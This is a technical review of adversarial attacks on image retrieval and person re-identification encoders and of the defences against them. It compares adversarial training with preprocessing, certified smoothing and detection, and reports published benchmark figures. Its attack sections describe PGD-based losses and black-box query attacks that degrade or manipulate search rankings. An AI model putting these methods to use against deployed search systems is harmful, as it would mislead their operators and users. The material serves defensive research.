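# Adversarial training as a baseline defence for metric-learning and retrieval models, alone and with input preprocessing

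## How retrieval by embeddings works and how it is attacked

A retrieval system takes an item, usually an image or a text, and returns the most similar items from a stored collection. Most current systems use a neural network, called the encoder, to turn each item into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Two items count as similar when their embeddings are close together. Metric learning means training the encoder so that these distances reflect similarity. Photographs of the same person, for example, should have closer embeddings than photographs of different people.

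Like other neural networks, such encoders are vulnerable to small changes in their input. An attacker can alter a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice and still move its embedding a long way, so the search returns the wrong items. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates such altered images during training and trains the encoder on them. Some developers also add a preprocessing step, such as resizing or compression, to damage the alteration before the image reaches the encoder.

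### From a photograph to a ranking

Person re-identification (re-ID) is a useful running example. A camera in a station records a pedestrian, and an operator wants every image of the same person from the other cameras. The pedestrian's image is the query, and the stored images form the gallery. *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (Fauzan, Doan and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical encoder, a ResNet-50 network that turns an image of 256 by 128 pixels into an embedding of 2,048 numbers and scales it to length one. The system embeds the gallery in advance. For each search, it embeds the query, computes its distance to every gallery embedding and sorts the gallery by distance. When all embeddings have length one, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same order, because the squared distance between u and v equals 2 − 2u·v.

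The alternative is a network that takes two images at once and predicts whether they match. Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, point out that this network must process each query together with every gallery image, so a large search requires too much computation to be practical.

Developers commonly train the encoder in one of two ways. They can train a classifier over the people in the training set and throw away its last layer afterwards, or they can train the distances directly with the triplet loss, which *FaceNet* (2015) made popular for face recognition. A triplet consists of an anchor a, a positive p (another image of the same person) and a negative n (an image of someone else). The loss is

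$$L(a,p,n)=\max\bigl(0,\;d(a,p)-d(a,n)+\gamma\bigr),$$

where d is the distance between embeddings and γ is the margin. Take a margin of 0.2. If the positive lies 0.5 from the anchor and the negative 0.9, the loss is zero and the triplet teaches the encoder nothing. If the negative lies only 0.6 away, the loss is 0.1, and the gradient draws the positive in and drives the negative out. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, call the difference d(a,p) − d(a,n) the hardness of the triplet. With embeddings of length one it runs from −2 to 2, and the loss vanishes once hardness falls to −γ or below.

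The choice of triplets matters a good deal, because their number grows with the cube of the dataset's size and an encoder soon handles most of them correctly. Hermans and colleagues therefore fill each batch with a few images of each of several people (in one set-up, four images of each of 18 people). For every image, they take the farthest positive and the nearest negative in the batch. Picking the hardest triplets from the whole dataset works badly because it keeps selecting outliers and mislabelled images.

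### Scoring a ranking

R@1, which re-ID papers call Rank-1, is the share of queries whose first result is correct. It ignores everything below the first place. *Person Re-identification* (2016) gives the reason for a second measure: a query often has several true matches in the gallery, and two systems that find the first one equally well may differ in how many of the others they recover. Average precision covers the whole list. If a query has m true matches and the k-th of them stands at rank r_k, then

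$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{k}{r_k}.$$

With true matches at ranks 1, 4 and 10, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10)/3 = 0.6, although R@1 counts the query as a full success. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this value over all queries. An attack that displaces only the first result can greatly reduce R@1 while preserving much of the mAP, so it matters which of the two a paper reports.

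Five datasets recur in this literature:

- Market-1501 holds 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras on the campus of Tsinghua University.
- DukeMTMC-reID (Duke, for short) holds 36,411 images of 1,404 people from eight cameras at Duke University.
- CUB-200-2011 (CUB) holds photographs of birds from 200 species.
- Cars-196 (Cars) holds photographs of 196 models of car.
- Stanford Online Products (SOP) holds product photographs from online listings, with each product as its own class.

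The standard Market-1501 test uses 3,368 queries and, for each query, ignores gallery images of the same person from the same camera. Papers give the gallery size as 19,732 or 15,913 images, depending on whether they count the junk images that the test leaves out. Fauzan and colleagues' ResNet-50 reaches 94.3% Rank-1 and 86.2% mAP, and *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports 96.5% and 92.5% with a much larger vision-language model. These are clean accuracies, measured on unmodified images, and they leave little room for improvement. Robust accuracy is the same measurement on images that a stated attack has altered.

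### The budget and the PGD step

An attacker who could repaint the whole photograph would always win, so researchers limit the change. The budget ε caps how far any single pixel value may move. With ε = 8/255, a colour value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. The allowed perturbations form the set

$$\Gamma=\{\,r:\ \lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,\ \ x+r\ \text{is a valid image}\,\}.$$

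Within this set the attacker looks for the perturbation that does the most damage, and the standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for image classifiers. One step is

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Bigl(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x^{(t)}}L\bigl(x^{(t)}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

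The attacker holds the encoder's weights fixed and computes how the loss L changes with each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount α. The projection Π then clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value or outside the valid range. To lower a loss instead of raising it, the attacker subtracts the step.

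Zhou and Patel train with ε = 8/255, α = 1/255 and eight steps, which is just enough for a pixel to change by the full ε if every step moves it in the same direction. For testing, they allow 32 steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε, and I-FGSM, its repeated version, is an older name for PGD.

Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and small object photographs, so it does not settle the question for losses built on distances.

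### Why distances replace the class score

To attack a classifier, the attacker can simply use the classification loss as L and raise it until the correct class no longer scores highest. A retrieval model has no correct class to target. In re-ID, the people in the test set do not appear in the training set, so the model has no class for them and outputs only a ranking of the gallery.

Attacking the classifier that the developer used in training can fail to disrupt retrieval, as Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*. Two images of one person may both cross the boundary into another class but remain as close to each other as before. The search then still works, even though the classifier is wrong about both images.

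The same gap affects defences. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 classifier on the CIFAR-10 object dataset, froze its encoder and refitted only the last layer on clean images. Accuracy under PGD fell from 54.0% to 50.8%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. Some of the robustness was evidently in the original last layer, which a retrieval system discards. The loss is modest and CIFAR-10 is not a retrieval task, but a drop is what one would expect.

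PGD cannot attack the rank directly. A rank is a whole number, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the order unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker needs a smooth substitute, which in practice is a loss based on distances between embeddings.

### Attacks that move an embedding away from its identity

The simplest of these losses uses only the image under attack. *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2020) introduced the Self Metric Attack (SMA), which maximises the distance between the embeddings of the altered image and the clean original. The attack starts from a copy of the original with random noise added, because at the original itself the distance is zero and the gradient gives no usable direction. Work on CUB, Cars and SOP uses the same goal under the name embedding shift (ES).

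Metric-IFGSM, from Bai and colleagues, increases the distance between an image and other images of the same identity. In the original version, the attacker alters gallery images, using the query as the reference point. Later evaluations mostly alter the query. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, noise on the gallery images cut the similarity between a query and its true match from 0.829 to 0.105 and raised the query's similarity to a different person from 0.120 to 0.803.

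One reference image is often enough. By the triangle inequality, an embedding that moves far from one image of a person must also move away from that person's other images, provided these lie close together. But it may move into an empty region, where no stranger's image is near enough to overtake the true matches. The Furthest-Negative Attack (FNA), also from Bouniot and colleagues, supplies a destination. It finds the identity whose average embedding lies farthest from the image, then raises

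$$L_{\mathrm{FNA}}(\hat x)=\sum_{g\,\in\,\text{same identity}} d(\hat x,g)\;-\sum_{g\,\in\,\text{farthest identity}} d(\hat x,g).$$

Bouniot and colleagues tested the three attacks on the queries of Market-1501 with ε = 5/255 and 15 steps. The mAP of an undefended ResNet-50 fell from 76.02% to 3.20% under Metric-IFGSM, 2.34% under SMA and 0.53% under FNA. Altering all 3,368 queries took between 250 and 310 seconds on one graphics card, or less than a tenth of a second per image. With ε = 8/255, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues found that the same attacks, in the same order, reduced undefended Rank-1 on Market-1501 from 92.01% to 1.95%, 0.26% and 0.17%. On Duke, no query returned a correct first result under FNA.

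The choice among these attacks hardly matters against an undefended model, but it starts to matter once a defence is in place and the scores differ more. SMA's result also means that an attacker without a second photograph of the person is at little disadvantage.

### Attacks that move chosen items up or down

A seller in an online shop may have a narrower aim, such as raising one product in the results or lowering a competitor's. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines four such attacks. In a candidate attack (CA) the attacker alters the stored item, and in a query attack (QA) the attacker alters the search image. CA+ and QA+ improve the rank of the chosen items, while CA− and QA− worsen it. Each attack expresses the desired order as inequalities between distances, and the attacker lowers a loss that adds up the violations. Below, a tilde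 marks the altered image and x runs over the whole collection.

| Attack | Image altered | Effect sought | Loss, summed over x and the chosen queries or candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA+ | candidate c | c rises for chosen queries q | $\max(0,\ d(q,\tilde c)-d(q,x))$ |
| CA− | candidate c | c sinks for chosen queries q | $\max(0,\ d(q,x)-d(q,\tilde c))$ |
| QA+ | query q | chosen candidates c rise | $\max(0,\ d(\tilde q,c)-d(\tilde q,x))$ |
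| QA− | query q | chosen candidates c sink | $\max(0,\ d(\tilde q,x)-d(\tilde q,c))$ |

Success is measured by the item's position as a percentage of the list, with 0 at the top. For CA+, items are paired with queries at random, so the average position before the attack is about 50. With ε = 8/255 and one query, CA+ moved items on undefended ResNet-18 encoders to an average position of 0.0 on CUB, 0.2 on Cars and 0.1 on SOP. CA− started with items in the top 1% and moved them to 100.0 on CUB, 100.0 on Cars and 99.3 on SOP. The query attacks did about as well.

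Targeting several queries at once is harder, because one item cannot lie close to two queries that are far apart. On handwritten digits, with a far larger budget of 77/255, CA+ reached position 3.3 for one query and only 15.9 for ten. Unrelated items in the results can reveal a query attack, so Zhou, Wang and colleagues add a variant with a penalty that keeps the original top results near the top.

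In the last type of attack, a query returns the results of a different image altogether. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, start from a harmless carrier image, such as a flower, and alter it until its embedding matches that of a hidden target, such as a photograph of a tower. They minimise

$$1-\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x_{\text{target}})+\lambda\lVert x-x_{\text{carrier}}\rVert^2,$$

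where φ is the encoder and λ sets the price of visible change. There is no hard budget here, only the penalty. Their motive was privacy: a user could check whether a sensitive photograph is in a search engine's index without uploading it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues ran a version with a fixed budget against random pairs of images and reached cosine similarities of 0.88 on CUB, 0.87 on Cars and 0.85 on SOP, where 1 would mean identical embeddings.

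### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs white-box access, meaning a copy of the encoder with its weights, to compute gradients for any of the losses above. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and has two main options. They can build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, or send many queries to the real system and infer from the answers which changes help.

Retrieval gives the second kind of attacker less to work with than classification does, since the system returns a list of images without labels or scores. *QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed that the list is enough. The attack scores each attempt by how much its top results overlap with the original ones, giving more weight to the higher ranks. It also trains a substitute model on the target's results by sending in one image, reusing some of the returned images as new queries, and taking triplets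 from each returned ordering. Training the substitute takes 1,111 queries, once per target system. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weak protection, as the attack succeeded 98% of the time against Bing Visual Search with an average of 33 queries per image.

Researchers nevertheless evaluate defences mostly with white-box attacks because, as Zhou and Patel argue, an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as much damage as one with less. A model that withstands white-box attacks should therefore also withstand attacks made with less knowledge. This argument fails under gradient masking, where misleading gradients weaken the attack and make the model look robust when it isn't. It also assumes an adaptive attack, which accounts for the entire defence, including any preprocessing.

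### The objective of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into a single formula. They wrote it for a classifier. With a triplet loss and an encoder φ with weights θ it becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(A,P,N)}\Bigl[\max_{r_a,r_p,r_n\in\Gamma}L\bigl(\phi_\theta(A+r_a),\,\phi_\theta(P+r_p),\,\phi_\theta(N+r_n)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbations to a triplet of images A, P and N that raise the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. In each training step, the developer runs PGD on the batch with the weights frozen, then updates the weights using the altered images.

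If PGD found the exact inner maximum and the remaining loss were close to zero, no perturbation within the budget could reverse the order of the training triplets. But PGD finds only an approximate maximum, and test images differ from training images, so the trained encoder's robustness has to be measured. With a triplet loss, the full inner maximum can also be so hard that training ends in model collapse, where all embeddings are so close together that retrieval stops working. Defences for retrieval therefore often weaken the inner attack or give it a different goal.

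## Why new defences are compared with adversarial training

Attacks bring an undefended encoder's accuracy close to zero, so outperforming one is too easy a test for a new defence. New defences are usually compared with adversarial training instead, even in the newest work. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) proposes a defence for systems that locate a camera by retrieving similar photographs with known positions. Its baseline is plain adversarial training with the same attack and training schedule as the proposed method.

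### The case for the default

Adversarial training directly optimises what the evaluation measures, because it trains the encoder against the same kind of PGD attack used in the test. Other defences rely on an assumption about the attack. A smoothing filter, for example, helps only if the perturbation consists of fine detail that the filter removes, and an attacker can look for a perturbation that survives it.

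The training perturbations have to be recomputed as the encoder changes, however. Bai and colleagues proposed offline adversarial training, which generates the altered images in advance and adds them to the training set. Online adversarial training computes new perturbations at every step, against the current weights. On Market-1501, Rank-1 under FNA with ε = 8/255 is 0.36% after offline training and 18.14% after online training. This is probably because the stored images only train the encoder against perturbations computed for older weights, while the attacker targets the final weights.

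Adversarial training also adds no computation at query time. The developer embeds the gallery again with the new weights, and searches then run as before. There is no separate filter or detector for an attacker to bypass.

Adversarial training works with almost any encoder because it needs only a loss whose gradient can be computed with respect to the input pixels. Zhou and Patel apply it to ResNet-18 encoders with a triplet loss. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues apply it to re-ID networks trained with both a classification loss and a triplet loss, and Kira and colleagues apply it to place-recognition models built on DINOv2, a large pretrained vision transformer. So it's reasonable to expect anyone who proposes a defence to compare it with adversarial training.

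New defences are probably compared with adversarial training mainly because of its record under adaptive attacks. Zhou and Patel recount how researchers broke defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs, and found that combining several weak defences still gave a weak defence. Many preprocessing and randomisation defences also failed once attackers took them into account, for instance by computing gradients through the transformation. Adversarial training remained among the most effective methods. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and there is less from retrieval.

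### Input transformations on their own

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues give the most useful retrieval results, for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501. Two of the defences are simple filters. Bit squeezing reduces the number of colour levels, so rounding may remove small changes to a pixel. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Each cell gives mAP and Rank-1 in per cent, and all attacks use ε = 8/255.

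| Defence | Clean | FNA | SMA | Metric-IFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.49 / 92.01 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.26 | 1.25 / 1.95 |
| Bit squeezing | 77.46 / 91.54 | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.31 / 0.24 | 1.03 / 1.40 |
| Median smoothing | 78.55 / 91.95 | 0.68 / 0.89 | 3.57 / 4.84 | 3.77 / 6.41 |
| Both filters | 77.22 / 90.06 | 1.33 / 2.08 | 6.98 / 10.15 | 6.31 / 11.58 |
| Offline adversarial training | 76.85 / 90.97 | 0.30 / 0.36 | 0.45 / 0.39 | 1.41 / 2.35 |
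| Online adversarial training | 69.69 / 88.24 | 8.57 / 18.14 | 22.85 / 35.69 | 17.97 / 34.65 |

Under FNA, an encoder with no defence returns a correct first result for about six of 3,368 queries. Bit squeezing leaves that number at six. Median smoothing raises it to 30, both filters together to 70, and online adversarial training to 611. The filters help a little against the weaker attacks, and using both lowers clean Rank-1 by only two points. But nobody could rely on a system that answers 2% or even 10% of attacked queries correctly. If the attacks in the table were not designed to account for the filters, an adaptive attack would lower these scores further.

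The pattern holds on Duke, where both filters reach 0.63% Rank-1 under FNA and online adversarial training reaches 13.64%. It also holds on Market-1501 for APNet, an attention-based re-ID network, where both filters reach 4.39% and online adversarial training reaches 17.45%.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues took the rows for these comparisons from a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues. The adversarial-training score is probably too low, because an encoder that Zhou, Zhao and colleagues adversarially trained themselves scores much higher. A higher score would widen the gap between adversarial training and the filters.

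### Limits of the default

Adversarial training improves robustness empirically, but it doesn't prove that a model has no damaging perturbations. If PGD fails to find one, a better attack may still succeed.

Robust accuracy also depends on the attacker's budget, ε. Raising ε by a quarter, from 8/255 to 10/255, cuts Rank-1 under FNA in the online row by about half, from 18.14% to 9.41%. The type of attack matters as much, since the same encoder scores nearly twice as high under SMA as under FNA. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names both the attack and the budget.

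Robustness may also carry over poorly to new data. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues adversarially trained one ResNet-50 on Duke and another on Market-1501, then tested both on Duke. The Duke-trained model had a clean Rank-1 accuracy of 74.55%, compared with 29.35% for the Market-trained model. Under the FNA attack, their accuracy fell to 39.27% and 10.89%, so training on a different dataset reduced robust accuracy proportionally more than clean accuracy.

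Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs, which affects every user, attacked or not. In the online row for Market-1501, Rank-1 drops by under four points but mAP by nearly nine, so reporting only Rank-1 understates the loss. Losses are larger on other datasets. On MSMT17, a larger re-ID dataset, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Zhou, Zhao and colleagues falls from 76.63% clean Rank-1 to 42.82%. Kira and colleagues put the loss in earlier work on CUB and SOP at about 15 to 26 points of R@1. Zhou and Patel add that adversarial training requires a lot of computation and tends to overfit the adversarial examples seen in training.

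### Certified retrieval

A developer who needs a guarantee has to use a method other than adversarial training. In *RetrievalGuard*, Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022) calculate a radius for each correctly answered query and prove that no perturbation smaller than that radius can make the first result wrong. They measure a perturbation by its Euclidean length over all pixels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, rather than by the largest change to any pixel.

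The proof starts from the query's margin d, which is its distance to the nearest gallery item of another class minus its distance to the nearest item of its own class. If the query's embedding moves by less than d/2, each distance changes by less than d/2, so the nearest item is still of the right class.

The proof then has to limit how far the embedding can move. An ordinary network gives no useful limit, so Wu and colleagues replace the encoder h with an average over noisy copies of the image:

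$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[h(x+z)\bigr].$$

When a perturbation is short compared with the noise level σ, the noisy copies of the original and of the altered image overlap heavily, and their average embeddings must lie close together. If h produces embeddings of length one, the certified radius is

$$r=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac{d}{8}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and d is the margin under g. With σ = 1 and a margin of 0.4, the radius is about 0.25.

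In practice the system has to estimate the average. Wu and colleagues use 100,000 noisy copies per image, which takes about three minutes on one graphics card and gives a certificate with 99% confidence. With 10,000 copies the estimate is less precise, and they have to reject 14% of the queries the estimated model answers correctly, compared with roughly 4% at 100,000. More noise allows larger radii but lowers the share of queries the system answers correctly.

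The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including those not yet invented, which adversarial training can't offer. But the radii are tiny compared with the perturbations used in the usual tests. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a perturbation that changes each of them by 8/255 has a length of about 12.2. The margin cannot exceed 2, so the formula certifies at most about 1.35σ. Even at σ = 1, the highest noise level that Wu and colleagues tried, this is too short to cover a change of 1/255 to every value. The certificate therefore cannot replace a measurement of robust accuracy at 8/255.

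*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to image-to-text retrieval and adds a small denoising network before the encoder and a correction module after it. On the COCO dataset of captioned photographs, the SigLIP 2 encoder ranks a correct caption first for 67.7% of clean images. With σ = 0.25, the method certifies 27.3% of images at a radius of 0.125 and 16.0% at 0.5. These rates are far lower than on ImageNet classification because many COCO captions describe similar scenes and lie close together, which leaves small margins.

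### Detecting attacked queries

A detector tries to recognise attacked queries without changing the encoder. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency*, build one that uses the search results. They noticed that the results for an attacked query tend to be less similar to the query and to each other, and that results from different re-ID models tend to overlap less. Their detector sends the query to several models and measures these similarities and overlaps for the top 15 results. It then passes the measurements to a small classifier trained on clean and attacked queries.

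On Market-1501 and Duke, the area under the detector's ROC curve exceeds 97.5%, so the detector scores a random attacked query higher than a random clean one more than 97.5% of the time. The main threat model favours the defender because the attacker knows the target encoder but not the other models. Wang and colleagues therefore also test two adaptive attacks that take the whole system into account. *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (2023) applies detection, without labelled examples of attacks, to systems that store images as short binary codes.

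Unlike adversarial training, detection preserves full accuracy on clean queries that raise no alarm and alerts the operator to an attack. However, it does not give the operator the right answer, and false alarms can be a serious problem. Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, simulated a robot that ignores flagged position estimates and changes speed to avoid further attacks. A detector that caught 75% of attacks and wrongly flagged 25% of clean images roughly halved the mean position error but did not change the maximum error.

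In that simulation, the attacker attacked 10% of the images at a safe speed and 70% at an unsafe one. If 1% of queries were attacked, about 97% of the same detector's alarms would be false.

### Augmentation without attacks

Developers can also train on altered images without computing any attack, which avoids the repeated gradient steps that make adversarial training slow. Wu and colleagues, for example, add Gaussian noise to all three images of each triplet. Their noise-trained encoders had better certified recall than ordinary ones in every setting they compared on SOP. Those encoders average over the same kind of noise at query time, so the result is little evidence of how a noise-trained encoder would perform under PGD without that averaging. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues mention a 2022 re-ID defence by Gong, Huang and Chen, which uses augmentation to learn features that change little with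 colour channel and scale.

### Recent defences that leave the baseline out

Some defences from 2025 and 2026 avoid adversarial training, and a few are not compared with it at all. Malone and colleagues mention it only as background. They simulated detectors, rather than building them, to find out how accurate a detector would have to be. The attack in their main experiments also alters the features after the encoder has computed them. Adversarial training on pixels would not address such an attack, so the omission matters little.

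A more common reason is the computation that adversarial training requires, especially for CLIP, a large model that embeds images and texts in the same space. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes CLIP's classification as retrieval because the model picks the class description whose embedding is most similar to the image's. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) rejects adversarial fine-tuning as cumbersome and defends the unchanged model at query time. Its method adds a second perturbation to the incoming image, chosen to push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, with the aim of moving it out of the region where the attacker put it. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift the image slightly in several directions, align the resulting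 features and average them. They report that this recovers up to 83.8% of the image-text similarity lost to an attack, without any training.

Xia and colleagues prefer certification because adversarial training gives no formal guarantee and takes a lot of computation for encoders that must handle many kinds of input. Their COCO retrieval results include no adversarially trained encoder. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) replaces distance with the output of a fine-tuned classifier, and its theoretical analysis compares this method with ordinary search by cosine or Euclidean distance.

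The computation required for adversarial training is a good reason to deploy another defence, but a poor reason to skip the comparison, because adversarially trained CLIP encoders are publicly available. Xia and colleagues used two of them, FARE and TeCoA, in their other experiments. In one, LLaVA-1.5, a model that generates text about images, captioned 100 images under an attack with ε = 16/255. Accuracy was 63% with their smoothed encoder, 44% with FARE and 51% with TeCoA. On clean images, it was 92%, 85% and 76%, respectively.

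The comparison matters most for defences that need no training. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) found in *ReACT-CLIP* that existing training-free defences for CLIP degrade sharply as attacks get stronger. If researchers compare these defences only with each other, under a mild attack, the one that performs best could still fail at a higher attack budget where an adversarially trained encoder works.

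## Choosing what the training attack perturbs and which loss it raises

Papers that name adversarial training as their baseline can use quite different procedures. The developer has to choose which images the training attack alters, which loss it raises, when to compute the perturbations and how many clean images to keep. The wrong choices can leave the trained encoder as vulnerable as an undefended one.

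Most current procedures follow the same loop:

1. Sample a batch with several images from each of several classes, and form triplets from it.
2. Hold the encoder's weights fixed. Add small random noise to the images under attack, then take one or more PGD steps that raise the attack loss and stay within the budget.
3. Embed the altered images, together with any clean images in the same triplets, and compute the training loss.
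4. Update the weights, discard the perturbations and return to step 1.

The loss that the attack raises in step 2 need not be the loss that training lowers in step 3. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, for example, fill each batch with images of 16 people, four per person. They attack these images with FNA, which pushes an embedding away from its own identity and towards the farthest one. They then train the encoder on the sum of a classification loss and a triplet loss with a margin of 0.3. FNA doesn't use triplets, so the developer can pick the hardest triplets after the attack has moved the embeddings, whereas an attack on the triplet loss needs the triplets first.

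### Which images to perturb

A classifier's loss on one image depends only on that image, its label and the weights, so PGD can attack a batch one image at a time. A metric loss can't be separated by image in this way. Suppose a batch holds 112 images, two from each of 56 classes. Each image is the anchor in 110 triplets, the positive in another 110 and the negative in another 110. Moving an image away from the other image of its class raises the loss in triplets where it is the anchor or the positive. But the same perturbation may move it away from anchors for which it is a negative, which lowers the loss in those triplets. The most damaging perturbation for one image therefore depends on all the others and on how the attack has already moved them.

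Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, set out three ways to handle this dependence. The most literal is to perturb every image at once:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{z_1\in B(x_1),\dots,z_n\in B(x_n)}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat L(z_i).$$

Here B(x) is the set of images within the budget around x, and L̂ is an image's loss averaged over all the pairs or triplets it forms with the rest of the data. Because the maximum is outside the sum, the attack has to optimise the perturbations for the whole dataset jointly. Ordinary training uses small batches with newly sampled triplets, so Panum and colleagues ruled this version out because it would take too much computation.

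Their second formulation perturbs one member of each pair or triplet. For the positive, it becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(a,p,n)\in T}\ \max_{z\in B(p)}L(a,z,n),$$

where T is the set of triplets. The maximum is now inside the sum, so PGD can attack each triplet separately.

The third formulation trains on clean images and adds a penalty for how far an attack can move each embedding:

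$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\hat L(x_i)+\lambda\max_{z\in B(x_i)}d(z,x_i)\Bigr].$$

The inner maximum is the same problem the Self Metric Attack solves, and it needs no labels. To see why the penalty should help, suppose no attack within the budget can move an embedding by more than δ. By the triangle inequality, altering all three images of a triplet changes each of its two distances by at most 2δ, so its hardness rises by at most 4δ. A triplet whose hardness starts below −4δ therefore keeps its order.

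Panum and colleagues trained with the second formulation and perturbed the positives rather than the negatives, because very small distances to negatives can make training unstable. The gradient of a distance with respect to an embedding is the difference between the two embeddings, scaled to length one. When the embeddings almost coincide, the gradient's direction is mostly noise, but its length does not shrink. Perturbing the positives also suits the attack the encoder will face. Distance is symmetric, so moving a positive away from its anchor is the same task as moving a query away from its match.

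They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with embeddings of 128 numbers. The training attack took a single gradient step from a random starting point. Besides the triplet loss, they used the contrastive loss, which draws pairs of images from the same class together and pushes pairs from different classes apart. The table gives R@1 in per cent, on clean images and under a five-step PGD attack with ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6/255.

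| Dataset | Loss | Undefended, clean / attacked | Adversarially trained, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | contrastive | 59.1 / 3.9 | 58.2 / 20.3 |
| CUB | triplet | 59.3 / 4.0 | 53.4 / 16.9 |
| Cars | contrastive | 74.0 / 1.4 | 72.1 / 35.7 |
| Cars | triplet | 74.0 / 0.7 | 71.9 / 36.2 |
| SOP | contrastive | 71.8 / 0.7 | 66.7 / 53.6 |
| SOP | triplet | 69.6 / 0.2 | 64.0 / 39.3 |

The best result is on SOP, where the contrastive encoder returns a correct first result for 53.6% of attacked queries and loses about five points on clean ones. On CUB, four in five attacked queries still fail. The choice of training loss makes little difference on Cars but a 14-point difference on SOP. These results were early evidence that training with an attack that takes little compute and perturbs only one member of each triplet can produce meaningful robustness. But the perturbation budget is less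 than a third of the 8/255 used in later papers, so the scores can't be compared with theirs.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, Ke (2025) adapted several classifier defences to embeddings. One of them, TRADES, adds a penalty on the difference between the outputs for the clean and the attacked image, which is close to the third (penalty) formulation when the outputs are embeddings. Ke trained MobileNetV2 encoders and attacked them with ten PGD steps at 8/255. On CUB, robust R@1 was 10.81% with TRADES and 17.98% with ordinary adversarial training. On In-Shop, a dataset of clothing photographs, it was 11.36% with TRADES, 38.06% with ordinary adversarial training and 16.25% with no defence.

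This poor result may mean only that the weight on the penalty, λ, was too low, since TRADES also had the highest clean accuracy of all the methods on all three datasets, higher even than no defence. Anyone who uses this formulation should try several values of λ before concluding that it fails.

More recent methods treat the members of a triplet differently from one another. Kira and colleagues describe CA-TRIDE as perturbing anchors separately from positives and negatives.

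### Preparing the perturbations once or at every step

In 2019, Bai and colleagues proposed an offline method that differs from the loop above. They attacked every training image once, against an ordinary model with frozen weights, then trained a new model on the attacked and original images together.

On Market-1501, with ε = 5/255, an attack cut the mAP of an undefended ResNet-50 from 77.52% to 0.367%. The retrained model scored 74.14% on the same attacked gallery and 76.69% on the clean one. All the attacked images were generated from the original, undefended models. An attacker with the retrained model's weights would compute new perturbations for it, which this test did not include.

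Bouniot and colleagues ran that missing test in 2020. They reproduced the offline defence, attacked it directly with the same budget, and compared it with their online method, Guide-sampling Online Adversarial Training (GOAT). The table gives mAP in per cent on Market-1501.

| Training | Clean | Metric-IFGSM | SMA | FNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.02 | 3.20 | 2.34 | 0.53 |
| Offline | 70.11 | 2.57 | 1.66 | 0.58 |
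| GOAT, training attack SMA | 68.08 | 21.67 | 25.92 | 11.77 |
| GOAT, training attack FNA | 69.95 | 26.33 | 29.45 | 16.76 |

The offline model loses six points of clean mAP without gaining robustness, and under two of the three attacks it does slightly worse than the undefended model. Offline training is therefore useful only against an attacker who never sees the new weights, which makes it a very weak adversarial-training baseline for a paper to compare against.

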